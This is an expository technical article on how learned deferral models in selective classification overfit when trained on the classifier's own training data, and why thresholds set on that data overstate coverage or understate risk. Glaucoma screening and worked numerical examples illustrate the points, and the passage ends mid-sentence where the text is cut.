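# Overfitting in learned deferral models: why they misjudge the classifier they defer for, and how to reduce it

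## How a classifier is given the option to defer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "glaucoma" or "no glaucoma" for a photograph of the back of the eye. By default, it returns an answer for every input, even when it is probably wrong. Many systems therefore add a deferral model, which scores each case and determines whether to use the classifier's answer or send the case to an expert. The expert may be a person, such as a doctor or a content moderator, or a larger and more expensive model. Papers also call the deferral model a rejector, a selector or a selection function.

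Developers often fit the deferral model to data, so it can overfit by learning patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new cases. One form of overfitting is specific to deferral, because the deferral model has to learn where the classifier makes mistakes, and a classifier usually makes mistakes much less often on its own training data than on other data.

Glaucoma screening is a typical setting. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, used 101,442 eye photographs, of which only about 3% showed the disease. Suppose a screening programme lets a classifier settle the clear photographs and sends the rest to an eye specialist. Researchers analyse this arrangement as either selective classification or learning to defer. In selective classification, the classifier may abstain, and the analysis assumes nothing about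 who takes the case. In learning to defer, the decision also depends on the specialist's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who had chest X-ray triage in mind, point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the human expert may have information the model cannot get, for instance for privacy reasons.

### Coverage and selective risk

Write f for the classifier and g for the deferral decision, with g(x) = 1 if the classifier's answer on input x stands and g(x) = 0 if the case goes to the expert. (Learning-to-defer papers mostly use the opposite sign, with 1 for "defer".) Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage φ and selective risk R as

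φ = E[g(x)]

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here y is the true class, E is the average over the population of cases, and ℓ is a loss, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers. Multiplying the loss by g(x) removes the deferred cases, and dividing by φ gives the error rate among the answered cases.

Developers can't compute these population averages, so they estimate them from n labelled examples. If the classifier answers m of the n, the empirical coverage is m/n, and the empirical selective risk is the share of those m answers that are wrong. *GLiDE* (2026) uses the same formulas for a model that automates the predictions above a confidence threshold and defers the others.

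As an example, the table lists ten invented photographs, sorted by deferral score from highest to lowest. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the classifier answers that photograph and every one above it.

| Photograph | Score | Classifier correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
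| 4 | 0.92 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | no | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.81 | yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.72 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.64 | yes | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier answers seven of the ten photographs, so the empirical coverage is 7/10. One of the seven answers is wrong, so the selective risk is (1/10)/(7/10) = 1/7, or about 14.3%. This coverage and risk give one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

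People often summarize the curve by the coverage at a given risk, which is the largest coverage at which selective risk is at or below a stated level. Here the coverage at a risk of 5%, written C@5%, is 40%. C@15% is 70%, even though the risk at 50% coverage is above 15%. These figures depend on very few cases. If photograph 5 had counted as correct, C@5% would have been 70%. A confident mistake makes the curve much worse, so a dataset without such mistakes gives a badly wrong picture of it.

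The best possible score for this classifier would rank all seven correct answers above the three wrong ones, giving 70% coverage with no errors. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls the distance between the real curve and the ideal one the selective-classification gap. A deferral model can narrow the gap only by ranking the cases better.

### When deferring is the right decision

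Chow's rule, the classical answer from 1970, assigns a penalty to abstaining. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and an abstention has a fixed penalty c. If the classifier's answer on a photograph has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain whenever p is below 1 − c. For example, if the penalty for asking a specialist is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that with two classes c has to be below 0.5, because otherwise even random guessing would do at least as well as abstaining.

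Often nobody can say what the cost of deferring, c, should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of disengaging an autopilot. The alternative is to fix a target risk and maximise coverage, or to fix a target coverage and minimise risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the cost version and the two target versions all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts the answer when the expected loss on that input is below a cutoff and defers when it is above. The versions differ only in where they place the cutoff. On inputs exactly at the cutoff, the rule may have to choose at random.

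This result separates two tasks: using the score to rank cases correctly, and choosing a cutoff. If developers choose the cutoff from data, the score need not be a true probability. But Chow's cutoff of 1 − c requires a true probability, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates, which in practice they always are.

With an expert in the picture, deferring costs the fixed price c of asking plus the chance that the expert gets it wrong. Let q be the probability that the expert is correct on this input. Answering costs 1 − p and deferring costs c + (1 − q), so deferring is cheaper when

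q − p > c

that is, when the expert's probability of being correct exceeds the classifier's by more than the cost of asking. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule in this form, with Chow's rule as the special case in which deferring always costs the same. Mozannar and Sontag treat the case c = 0. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state it for any fixed classifier and any loss: defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c.

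The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose c = 0.05, and on a blurred photograph the classifier is right with probability 0.70 and the specialist with probability 0.72. The gain from asking the specialist is 0.02, which is less than c, so the classifier should answer. On a sharper photograph with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, the gain is 0.09, which is more than c, so the case should go to the specialist. A confidence cutoff of 0.80 would instead send the blurred photograph to the specialist and leave the sharper one to the classifier.

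How well Chow's rule works depends on the expert. Narasimhan and colleagues tested it with an expert model trained on only some of the classes. Once Chow's rule deferred many cases, it did much worse than the alternatives because it kept sending the expert images from the other classes, which the expert could only guess at. With an expert trained on all the classes, Chow's rule was competitive.

Specialists also have limited time. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, treat this as a budget, the maximum share of cases the system may defer. A budget of 10% means a target coverage of at least 90%.

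### Three ways to build a deferral rule

The ideal rules use p and q, which nobody knows. Practical methods differ in how they estimate these probabilities or avoid estimating them.

**A threshold on softmax confidence.** A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw outputs into a positive number for each class, with the numbers summing to one. The largest number is the softmax confidence. The system answers when this confidence reaches a threshold and defers otherwise, so there is no deferral model to train. This crude method can work well. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv found an error rate of about 10% at 60% coverage. Another score, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, gave an error rate of more than 20% at the same coverage. Softmax confidence has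 two weaknesses: it comes from the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to flag, and it contains no information about the expert.

**A separate deferral model, trained afterwards.** Developers first train the classifier and freeze it. They then run it on labelled examples and give each one a correctness label, which records whether the classifier got it right. A second model learns to predict that label from the photograph, the classifier's outputs or both, and a threshold on its output determines whether the classifier or the expert answers. To account for the expert's accuracy, the training data must also include the expert's answers. Narasimhan and colleagues, for instance, train only a "defer" output on top of the frozen classifier, with a loss that weighs the classifier's errors against the cost of the expert. Their diagram begins with a single training sample, but the loss doesn't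 require both steps to use the same examples.

The method is appealing largely because it works with an existing classifier, and Soen and colleagues stress that retraining a modern model can be prohibitively expensive. The drawback, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, is that the classifier cannot benefit from information about which cases will be deferred.

**Joint training.** The classifier and the deferral rule can instead learn together under one loss. A common design adds "defer" as one more class that the network can choose. Mozannar and Sontag show the potential benefit with a toy example, in which the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can draw only straight boundaries. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. With joint training, it can ignore the larger group and fit the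 smaller one, while the deferral rule learns to tell the groups apart. The advantage shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible, though Mozannar and Sontag argue that the expert's extra information can still matter.

Joint training can also make the deferral rate hard to adjust. Wundram and Baumgartner had to train ten models per learned method, each with a different deferral cost, to get a range of deferral rates. Small changes in the cost caused large changes in the rate.

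Their glaucoma study compares all three approaches. As the system deferred more photographs, accuracy on the rest (averaged over the two classes) rose for the softmax threshold, as it should. For both learned methods, it rose at first and then fell, starting at about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. The method with a separate second stage had apparently learned a shortcut, deferring mostly photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. The study covers only one dataset and two learned methods. It also did not vary the data used to train the deferral model, so it cannot show whether overfitting caused the drop in accuracy.

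### Four uses of data

Any system of this kind can need data for four purposes.

| Purpose | Softmax threshold | Separate deferral model | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the classifier | Inputs with true classes | Inputs with true classes | Inputs with true classes, plus the expert's answers |
| Fit the deferral model | Nothing | Inputs with correctness labels, plus the expert's answers if they count | The same data, in the same run |
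| Set the threshold | Scores, plus correctness labels for a target risk | The same | The same, or a new run with another deferral cost |
| Test the whole | Unused labelled cases | Unused labelled cases, plus the expert's answers if they count | Unused labelled cases, plus the expert's answers |

The two targets in the third row require different data. To reach a target coverage, developers only need to know how the scores are distributed, so they can use unlabelled photographs. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a study of which cases such systems defer, sets its thresholds this way on held-out data, meaning examples the classifier was not trained on. To reach a target risk, developers also need the true classes so that they can count the errors.

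Using separate data for each purpose requires more data. Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a trained classifier and split a validation set of about 10,000 images in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test the result. Wundram and Baumgartner divided their photographs 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets. There can be four purposes, so one of these three sets may have to serve two. Even with more than 100,000 photographs, the test set would contain only about 300 cases of glaucoma. A hospital with a few thousand images has far fewer to divide, so reusing some for more than one purpose is tempting.

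Using one dataset for several of these purposes causes errors. If the threshold is chosen on the test photographs, it will fit chance features of that sample, and the measured risk will tend to be too low. If the classifier and the deferral model are trained on the same photographs, the correctness labels will record how the classifier does on photographs it has already fitted rather than new ones, and nearly all of them may be "correct".

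## Why the classifier's training data misleads the deferral model

Training the deferral model on the classifier's own training data can cause three problems. The correctness labels show too few errors, because the classifier has already fitted the examples. The deferral model's inputs, such as the classifier's confidence, look different on fitted examples than on new ones. The deferral model may also overfit its own sample, as any learned model can. Papers often call all three problems "overfitting", but held-out data removes only the first two, because a deferral model can overfit held-out data too.

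### Labels from examples the classifier has fitted

Suppose a classifier gets 99.5% of its training photographs right and 90% of new ones. It then makes 50 errors on 10,000 training photographs and about 1,000 on 10,000 new ones. Suppose also that a mistake is 20 times as bad as asking the specialist. Chow's rule then defers any case where the classifier's probability of error is above 5%.

A deferral model fitted to the training labels will predict an average error probability of about 0.5%, so fewer than 10% of the photographs can have a predicted probability above 5%. To approach 10%, the model would have to find a group of about 1,000 photographs that contains all 50 errors. It will usually defer almost nothing. A hypothetical split into sharp and blurred photographs shows why.

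| | Photographs | Errors if new | Error rate if new | Errors in training | Error rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 10 | 0.125% |
| Blurred | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 40 | 2% |

When the deferral model is trained on labels from the classifier's training photographs, it estimates a 2% chance of error on a blurred photograph, so it defers nothing and the error rate on new cases stays at 10%. If it were trained on labels from new photographs instead, it would defer the blurred ones, giving 80% coverage and a selective risk (the error rate on the cases not deferred) of 2.5%.

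In this example, fitting has divided every error rate by 20, so blurred photographs still have higher error rates than sharp ones. A cutoff of 1% instead of 5% would defer exactly the right cases, and developers could find it with a modest sample of new examples. Memorisation can do more damage by changing which examples look difficult.

Large networks trained on small datasets commonly learn to classify every training example correctly, according to *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), which trains a network to output a confidence value along with its answer. Without errors to learn from, the network began to give low confidence to easy examples. The remedy was to crop, flip and mask the training images at random, which made some of them hard again.

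Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, also attribute the shortage of errors to the classifier's overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, their classifier misclassified 4.44% of training images and 34.04% of validation images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate was under 3% in both training and validation. Errors on MNIST are scarce because the task is easy, so a small held-out set would not supply more of them.

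The few errors left after training are probably not typical. A classifier that has memorised most of its difficult examples will still tend to miss those whose labels contradict the labels of similar examples, such as a healthy eye that a clerk filed as glaucoma. The classifier's answer, "no glaucoma", is right, but the correctness label marks it as wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 50 training errors are filing mistakes. Then 60% of the "wrong" answers in the deferral model's training data are really right. At the same rate of filing mistakes, they would make up only about 3% of the 1,000 errors on new photographs. The real share will vary between datasets. The borderline photographs that the classifier memorised are also labelled "correct", so the deferral model learns to accept cases it should defer. Changing the threshold cannot fix a ranking learned from such labels.

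Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, describe the same problem for models that predict the size of another model's error. A large error on an example usually shrinks once the example joins the training set. The chance that a classifier mislabels a photograph can therefore depend on whether it trained on that photograph. Lahlou and colleagues argue that an error predictor trained on examples the other model was trained on will generalise badly and usually underestimate uncertainty, but they do not measure the effect.

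Their own error predictor can take an extra input that is 1 if the example was in the classifier's training set and 0 if it was not. A deferral model trained only on the classifier's training data would have no training examples with a 0, but every case it handles in use would have a 0.

### Inputs that change when the classifier fits an example

Many deferral models use the classifier's confidence or its internal features, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Fitting the classifier to its training data changes these inputs too. Suppose the classifier's softmax confidence is above 0.99 on 9,800 of 10,000 training photographs, but on 7,000 of 10,000 new ones. The deferral model then has only 200 examples from which to learn what lower confidence means, and must use what it learned on 3,000 of every 10,000 new photographs.

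The deferral model's labels and inputs both have to come from a classifier that was not trained on the example. Suppose developers correct only the labels, marking each training photograph by whether a classifier trained without it would have got it right, and keep the original confidences as inputs. About 1,000 photographs are now labelled "wrong", most of them with a confidence above 0.99. From these data, the deferral model learns that high confidence means little, so it makes little use of an input that may be its best guide on new cases.

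How much this matters depends on the deferral model's inputs. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) sorts error predictors by what they use. Some have only the classifier's output. Others also have the original input, the classifier's internal features, or outside information, such as another model's features or an expert's notes. The classifier's outputs and internal features shift when it fits an example, but the original input and the expert's notes stay the same. A deferral model that uses only the input and notes therefore avoids the shift, though its correctness labels would still be misleading. The size of the shift's effect is unclear, because switching from training data to held-out data changes the labels and the inputs together.

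### Overfitting by the deferral model itself

A deferral model can also learn chance patterns in its own sample. Suppose the photographs have 200 yes-or-no attributes, such as the clinic or the camera, each present in a tenth of the photographs and unrelated to errors. Among 50 errors, each attribute should appear in about 5, but by chance about two of the 200 will appear in 11 or more. Photographs with those attributes will look more than twice as error-prone as average. Among 1,000 errors, an equally unlikely count would be about 123 instead of the expected 100, so the false signal would be much weaker.

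The deferral model overfits more easily when it has few errors to learn from, whatever the reason they are scarce. A held-out set of 500 photographs would also contain only about 50 errors. Its labels and inputs would reflect how the classifier behaves on photographs it hasn't seen, but chance patterns among the errors would be just as likely. A large network could memorise all 50, score perfectly on the photographs it was trained on, and learn nothing useful about new ones.

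### Deferral models that accepted almost everything

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained deferral models on a classifier's own training data. They used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. They froze two existing classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) with 83.9% validation accuracy and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50) with 68.7%. Each deferral model was a copy of one of these networks with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the training images and tested it on the validation images, for all four pairings of deferral model and classifier.

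"Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss" compared four losses. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for a yes-or-no label, here "correct" or "wrong". Focal loss is a variant of it that gives less weight to examples the model already handles well. The true-class-probability loss, from Corbière and colleagues, trains the deferral model to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The fourth is the steep slope loss, which the paper introduced.

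The table shows the ViT deferral model's results, averaged over three runs. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not depend on the cutoff, and random scores give an AUC of 50%.

| Classifier | Loss | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
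| ViT | Cross-entropy | 99.99% | 0.02% | 51.6% |
| ViT | Focal | 99.15% | 1.35% | 52.4% |
| ViT | True class probability | 99.73% | 0.00% | 60.1% |
| ViT | Steep slope | 87.52% | 38.27% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 99.90% | 0.20% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Focal | 93.66% | 7.71% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-50 | True class probability | 94.25% | 0.00% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Steep slope | 68.32% | 67.53% | 74.3% |

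With cross-entropy, the deferral model accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its ranking was barely better than random. The paper describes the three older losses as accepting over 99% of correct answers and catching under 1% of wrong ones "in all cases", but the focal-loss results do not quite fit that description, nor does the 94.25% acceptance rate for true class probability. The zero catch rates for true class probability are also partly due to the scoring rule, which counts a wrong answer as caught only if its score is below 0.001.

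The steep slope loss works on the signed distance z between an image's features and the boundary that separates "accept" from "defer". A positive z means "accept". The loss first squeezes z into the range from −1 to 1:

u = z / (1 + |z|)

It then applies one curve to correct answers and another to wrong ones:

loss for a correct answer = exp(−α⁺u) − exp(−α⁺)

loss for a wrong answer = exp(α⁻u) − exp(−α⁻)

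(The formula printed in the paper reverses the signs of u, which contradicts its description of the curves.) The loss falls towards zero as z grows for a correct answer, and as z becomes more negative for a wrong one. The constants α⁺ and α⁻ set the steepness. With the ViT deferral model, Luo and colleagues used α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 3. The loss is then at most about 2.35 for deferring a correct answer and about 20 for accepting a wrong one, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

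The results in the table mean that, for the ViT classifier, the system answers about 83% of the images with an error rate of about 11.9%, compared with 16.1% if it answers all of them. That is a modest improvement for deferring one image in six. At a cutoff that accepts 95% of the correct answers, the steep-slope model also accepts 80% of the wrong ones. Results were worse with ResNet-50 as the deferral model, where the AUC was 64% for the ViT classifier and 68% for the ResNet-50 classifier. On images that Luo and colleagues had restyled or deliberately altered to fool the classifier, the ViT deferral model kept an AUC of 65% to 68%.

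Average precision for finding errors moved in the opposite direction from the other metrics, falling from 15.8% with cross-entropy to 10.3% with steep slope. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high acceptance rates of the other losses, but average precision depends only on how the scores are ranked. A random ranking would score about 16%, and a ranking with an AUC of 74% should do clearly better, so the calculation probably reversed the order of the scores.

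Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a deferral model's average loss on its training sample and its average loss on new cases. The bound shrinks as the sample grows. They assume that the correctness labels in the sample follow the same distribution as those on new cases, which is false for the classifier's own training data. In the example with 50 and 1,000 errors, a rule that accepts everything is wrong on 0.5% of the training photographs and 10% of new ones. More training photographs would not close that gap if the classifier's accuracy on each set stayed the same.

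### Overfitting, scarce errors or a hard task?

In their abstract, Luo and colleagues say the older losses failed because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones and because the two are hard to tell apart on complex data. In their introduction and conclusion, they call the failure overfitting. Their experiments do not fully support any of these explanations.

Scarcity explains the high acceptance rates better than it explains the poor ranking. If most answers are correct, even a good deferral model will rarely put the probability of an error above one half, which was the cutoff for cross-entropy. CIFAR-10, a simpler set of small images in ten classes, shows how little the share of errors caught can say about ranking. There, the true-class-probability model caught none of the wrong answers at its cutoff, yet its AUC was 92%. On ImageNet, the ranking itself failed. Luo and colleagues tried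 to compensate for the imbalance by giving wrong answers more weight in the cross-entropy loss:

| Weight on wrong answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.02% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 97.86% | 2.98% | 52.1% |
| 10 | 46.04% | 55.52% | 51.5% |
| 15 | 5.06% | 94.52% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 99.52% | 51.5% |

The extra weight moved the model from accepting nearly everything to deferring nearly everything, but the ranking stayed close to random throughout. The classifier probably made a fair number of errors on the training images, since even 99% accuracy would leave 12,000 among 1.2 million. Switching to the ResNet-50 classifier, which makes about twice as many errors on the validation images, did not help cross-entropy.

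Another of their experiments may be weaker evidence for scarcity than it first appears. A "class-balanced" version of cross-entropy, which weights examples by the size of their group, raised the AUC for the ViT pair from 51.6% to 65.6%. The usual formula for these weights is (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ) for a group of n examples. Luo and colleagues set β to 0.999, which gives any two groups of more than 5,000 examples weights within 1% of each other. If the code applied the formula to the whole training set, the weights hardly rebalanced anything, and the gain came from some other detail of the training.

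The task is also easier than an AUC of 51% suggests. Luo and colleagues' own loss reached an AUC of 74% with the same images and correctness labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already got useful rankings on ImageNet from softmax confidence alone. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 existing ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. One vision transformer had 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. These figures are not directly comparable with Luo and colleagues' 88% at 83% coverage because the classifiers differ, but many ImageNet errors can clearly be ranked.

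Luo and colleagues did not test softmax confidence on ImageNet, so their results don't show whether the steep slope loss beats having no deferral model there. On CIFAR-10 the difference was small, with an AUC of 91.5% for softmax confidence and 92.2% for steep slope. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that none of the published methods it compared, including Corbière and colleagues' deferral model, beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures.

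The evidence for the remaining explanation, overfitting, is thin. A deferral model that overfits its own sample should rank that sample well and new cases badly, but the ImageNet tables contain scores only for validation images. Luo and colleagues also trained each deferral model for a single pass through the data, which gave it little opportunity to memorise individual correctness labels. Underfitting could also explain the cross-entropy model's results, because a model that had learned little except that most answers are correct would produce the same ones.

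Misleading labels and inputs are still a plausible part of the cause, since every deferral model in the study learned from images that the classifier had fitted. They cannot explain the difference between 51% and 74%, because both losses used the same data. They may have kept the better model from exceeding 74%, but only a comparison with held-out training images could show that, and Luo and colleagues did not run one. Their study is good evidence that a learned deferral model can fail completely on a large dataset, but much weaker evidence about why.

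Later work has not settled the question. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (2022) treats the imbalance between correct and wrong labels as one of two main obstacles, alongside unfamiliar inputs, and presents a training method designed to handle both. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the selective-classification gap into five sources: noise in the true classes, limits of the classifier, ranking errors, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. They have no separate term for fitted labels, so a deferral model misled by those labels would add to the ranking errors.

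One of Rabanser and Papernot's experiments shows how much a correctness predictor can gain from labels collected on images the classifier wasn't trained on. They trained a classifier on 80% of the training images, and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. They then checked whether this network predicted errors on test images more accurately than the classifier's own confidence did, and how its advantage changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, it clearly grew for classifiers with ordinary softmax confidence, but stayed small when they used the averaged output of five classifiers instead. They measured accuracy by squared error, so part of the gain may come from correcting the level of the confidence rather than how it ranks the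 images.

Gollakota and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such differences. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, for example. For two-class problems, they proved that an error predictor can do substantially better than the classifier's own confidence only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of cases the predictor can identify. In their tests on bank-customer data, error predictors gained most on poorly calibrated classifiers and almost nothing on well-calibrated ones. A deferral model can therefore fail to improve on softmax confidence even when nothing is wrong with its training data.

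A classifier that is 99.5% confident and 99.5% accurate on its training photographs looks well calibrated there, so the deferral model has little to correct. On new photographs, the same classifier might be 98% confident but only 90% accurate. There may then be a lot to correct, but the deferral model can't learn this from the training photographs.

To separate the causes, researchers could train the same deferral model, with the same loss function, on three samples of equal size. The first would contain images the classifier was trained on, the second would contain held-out images, and the third would contain held-out images chosen so that classifier errors were as rare as in the first. The drop in ranking quality between models trained on the second and third samples would measure the effect of scarce errors. Any further drop for the model trained on the first sample would measure the effect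 of misleading labels and inputs. Comparing each model's score on its own training sample with its score on new images would show how much it had overfitted.

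## How overfitting makes coverage estimates too optimistic

A deferral system needs a threshold as well as a score, and developers usually have to predict how many cases it will handle without deferring before they deploy it. If they set the threshold or make the prediction using the classifier's training data, they will usually overestimate that number. This can happen even if the score ranks new cases well. It can also happen without a trained deferral model, because softmax confidence is also higher on training data than on new data.

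If the system has a target coverage, overfitting makes the classifier answer fewer new cases than planned, and the expert gets the rest. If it has a target risk instead, the classifier answers too many cases and makes more mistakes than the limit allows.

### When the target is a coverage

Suppose developers want the classifier to answer a share c of all cases. Write F_train(t) for the share of training examples with a deferral score below t, and F_new(t) for the same share among new cases. The developers choose the threshold τ so that

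F_train(τ) = 1 − c

This makes τ the 1 − c quantile of the training scores. For a target of 80%, a fifth of the training examples score below it. The realised coverage on new cases is

1 − F_new(τ) = c − [F_new(τ) − F_train(τ)]

New cases tend to score lower than training examples, so more of them fall below τ. The term in brackets is then positive and equals the shortfall in coverage. Measuring F_train more precisely does not reduce this shortfall.

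In the earlier example, the softmax confidence was above 0.99 on 9,800 of 10,000 training photographs but on only 7,000 of 10,000 new ones. A hospital that wants 98% coverage would set its threshold at 0.99 and expect to defer 200 of every 10,000 photographs, but it would defer 3,000. Running the classifier on unlabelled new photographs would reveal the problem.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measured the shortfall on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their ordinary classifier was 93.21% accurate on the test images, and they set its softmax thresholds on the training images. They also tested SelectiveNet, a jointly trained network. The table shows coverage on the test images and its difference from the target, in percentage points.

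| Target coverage | Softmax threshold | Difference | SelectiveNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.19% | −9.81 | 77.34% | +7.34 |
| 75% | 64.16% | −10.84 | 80.17% | +5.17 |
| 80% | 68.01% | −11.99 | 82.63% | +2.63 |
| 85% | 72.05% | −12.95 | 85.34% | +0.34 |
| 90% | 76.41% | −13.59 | 87.74% | −2.26 |
| 95% | 82.30% | −12.70 | 90.99% | −4.01 |
| Average miss | | 11.98 | | 3.63 |

The softmax misses are much too large to be due to chance. According to Rabanser and Papernot, setting a threshold for target coverage c on m cases from the population causes a random coverage error of about √(c(1 − c)/m). For a 90% target and 50,000 images, that is 0.13 points, a hundredth of the miss. Large misses are rare when developers set the threshold on held-out data instead. In the multi-class part of *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, four methods, including softmax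 confidence, never fell more than two points short of the target.

Softmax confidence is higher on training images than on new ones because training raises it directly. The classifier's loss falls as it gives more probability to the true class of each training image.

SelectiveNet's deferral score is a separate output between 0 and 1, and its training loss includes the penalty

λ · max(0, c − φ̂)²

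Here φ̂ is the average deferral score on the training images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero whenever the average is at or above the target, so it does not prevent excess coverage. The network answers when an image's score is above 0.5, so coverage is the share of images above that threshold, which can differ from the average score. If 77% of images scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.03, the average would be 0.70 but the coverage would be 77%, close to the table's figure for the 70% target. At a 95% target, coverage can exceed the target by at most five percentage points, while every new image whose score drops below 0.5 reduces it.

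This explanation is a conjecture, because Geifman and El-Yaniv do not discuss the change of sign and report coverage only on test images. The shortfalls could even come from the difference between the average score and the share of scores above 0.5, since an average of 0.95 is possible with a coverage of only 90%. The SelectiveNet column is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting than the softmax column.

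### When the target is an error rate

For a classifier that is already fixed, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) require the probability that the risk exceeds a target r\* to be below a small number δ. This probability is over samples drawn independently from the population, and the classifier's training data is not such a sample.

Write R_train(τ) for the error rate among training examples that score at least τ, and R_new(τ) for the error rate among new cases that do. Developers who use the training data choose

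τ = the lowest threshold with R_train(τ) ≤ r\*

and report the share of training examples above τ as the coverage at that risk. The realised risk is R_new(τ), which is usually higher. If the classifier's error rate on all its training examples is already below r\*, the lowest possible threshold passes the test. The system then defers nothing, and its realised risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate.

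The classifier in the earlier example was wrong on 0.5% of training photographs and 10% of new ones. If the error limit is 2.5%, the classifier appears from the training data to be able to answer every photograph, so its estimated coverage is 100%. At that coverage, its error rate on new photographs is four times the limit. The true coverage at this limit is about 80%, which the system would reach by deferring the blurred photographs.

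A stricter limit does not solve the problem. Suppose the hospital requires an error rate of at most 0.125%. Judging by the training data, the classifier should now answer only the sharp photographs, on which it made 10 errors in 8,000. The claimed coverage falls to 80%, which looks sensible, but the actual error rate is 2.5%, or 20 times the limit.

Real classifiers can have gaps this large. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified about 34% of new images, but a 5% error limit checked on the training images would let it answer everything.

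A threshold set for a target coverage is therefore too strict on new cases, which wastes the expert's time but usually makes the accepted answers more accurate than planned. If the threshold is instead set for a target risk, it is too lenient, and the system accepts extra mistakes that nobody checks because they are never sent to the expert.

### Choosing the best of many thresholds or models

A threshold looks better than it is when developers choose and test it on the same cases, even if those cases were held out from training, because the threshold that scores best probably benefited from chance.

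A threshold that meets a risk target on held-out data can miss it on fresh data, as *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows. The paper used language models to judge which of two summaries people would prefer, and let the models abstain when their confidence was low. The target was 90% agreement with people, or a selective risk of 10%. One baseline took the lowest threshold with a measured risk below 10% on 500 held-out cases, and the procedure was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the system answered 57.7% of the fresh cases on average, but it met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

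A success rate near one half is unsurprising for a threshold with no safety margin. If a threshold's true risk is exactly 10%, its measured risk will be too low about as often as too high. Searching for the lowest passing threshold makes failure more likely, because the search tends to pick thresholds where the sample happens to contain few errors. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

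Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, give a bound on the effect of the search. They study systems in which a cheap model answers some records and an expensive one answers the rest. Suppose each threshold that misses the target has at most a chance α of passing the check. If developers try K thresholds and take the lowest one that passes, then

chance of missing the target ≤ K · α

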